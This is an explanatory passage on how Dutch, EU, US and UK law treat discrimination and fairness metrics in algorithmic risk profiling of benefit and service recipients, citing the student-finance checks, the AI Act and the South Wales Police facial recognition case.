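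Research on the Dutch student-finance agency's checks for grant fraud shows why evidence is needed. It found that several of the agency's risk factors did not work. Staff had also selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. Some critics go further than asking for better evidence, and Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), for example, calls risk profiling "a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality".

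European Union discrimination law does not prescribe a fairness metric. Weerts reports that legal scholars generally consider conditional parity the closest match to the EU Court of Justice's test for indirect discrimination, if the analyst compares the right people and measures the right disadvantage. A court would still weigh the justification. Weerts accepts selection rates and error rates as evidence because both describe something that happens to a person, but considers calibration less useful.

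The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and, where appropriate, state how well the system performs for particular groups. This suggests comparing error rates, but the Act doesn't specify a metric or limit the gap between groups. It also allows providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date that applies is the one in the current consolidated text.

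In US disparate-impact law, the first question is whether a policy has unequal effects, usually differences in **selection rates**, and the second is whether the policy is justified. The federal government has been retreating from this law. In an April 2025 executive order, the president told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its own rules for organisations that receive its funding. Housing is partly protected because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency cannot overturn that by changing its rules. In the same ruling, the Court said that a claimant must identify the policy that caused a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists.

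Britain's equality duty sets no standard for either rate. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, in the ordinary sense rather than the statistical one. The duty regulates how an authority reaches a decision, not the resulting numbers, but it can still require the authority to measure something. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty in using live facial recognition, because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not have to find that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a council that bought a language model to rank families and never compared its results between groups could breach the duty even if there were no gaps between them.
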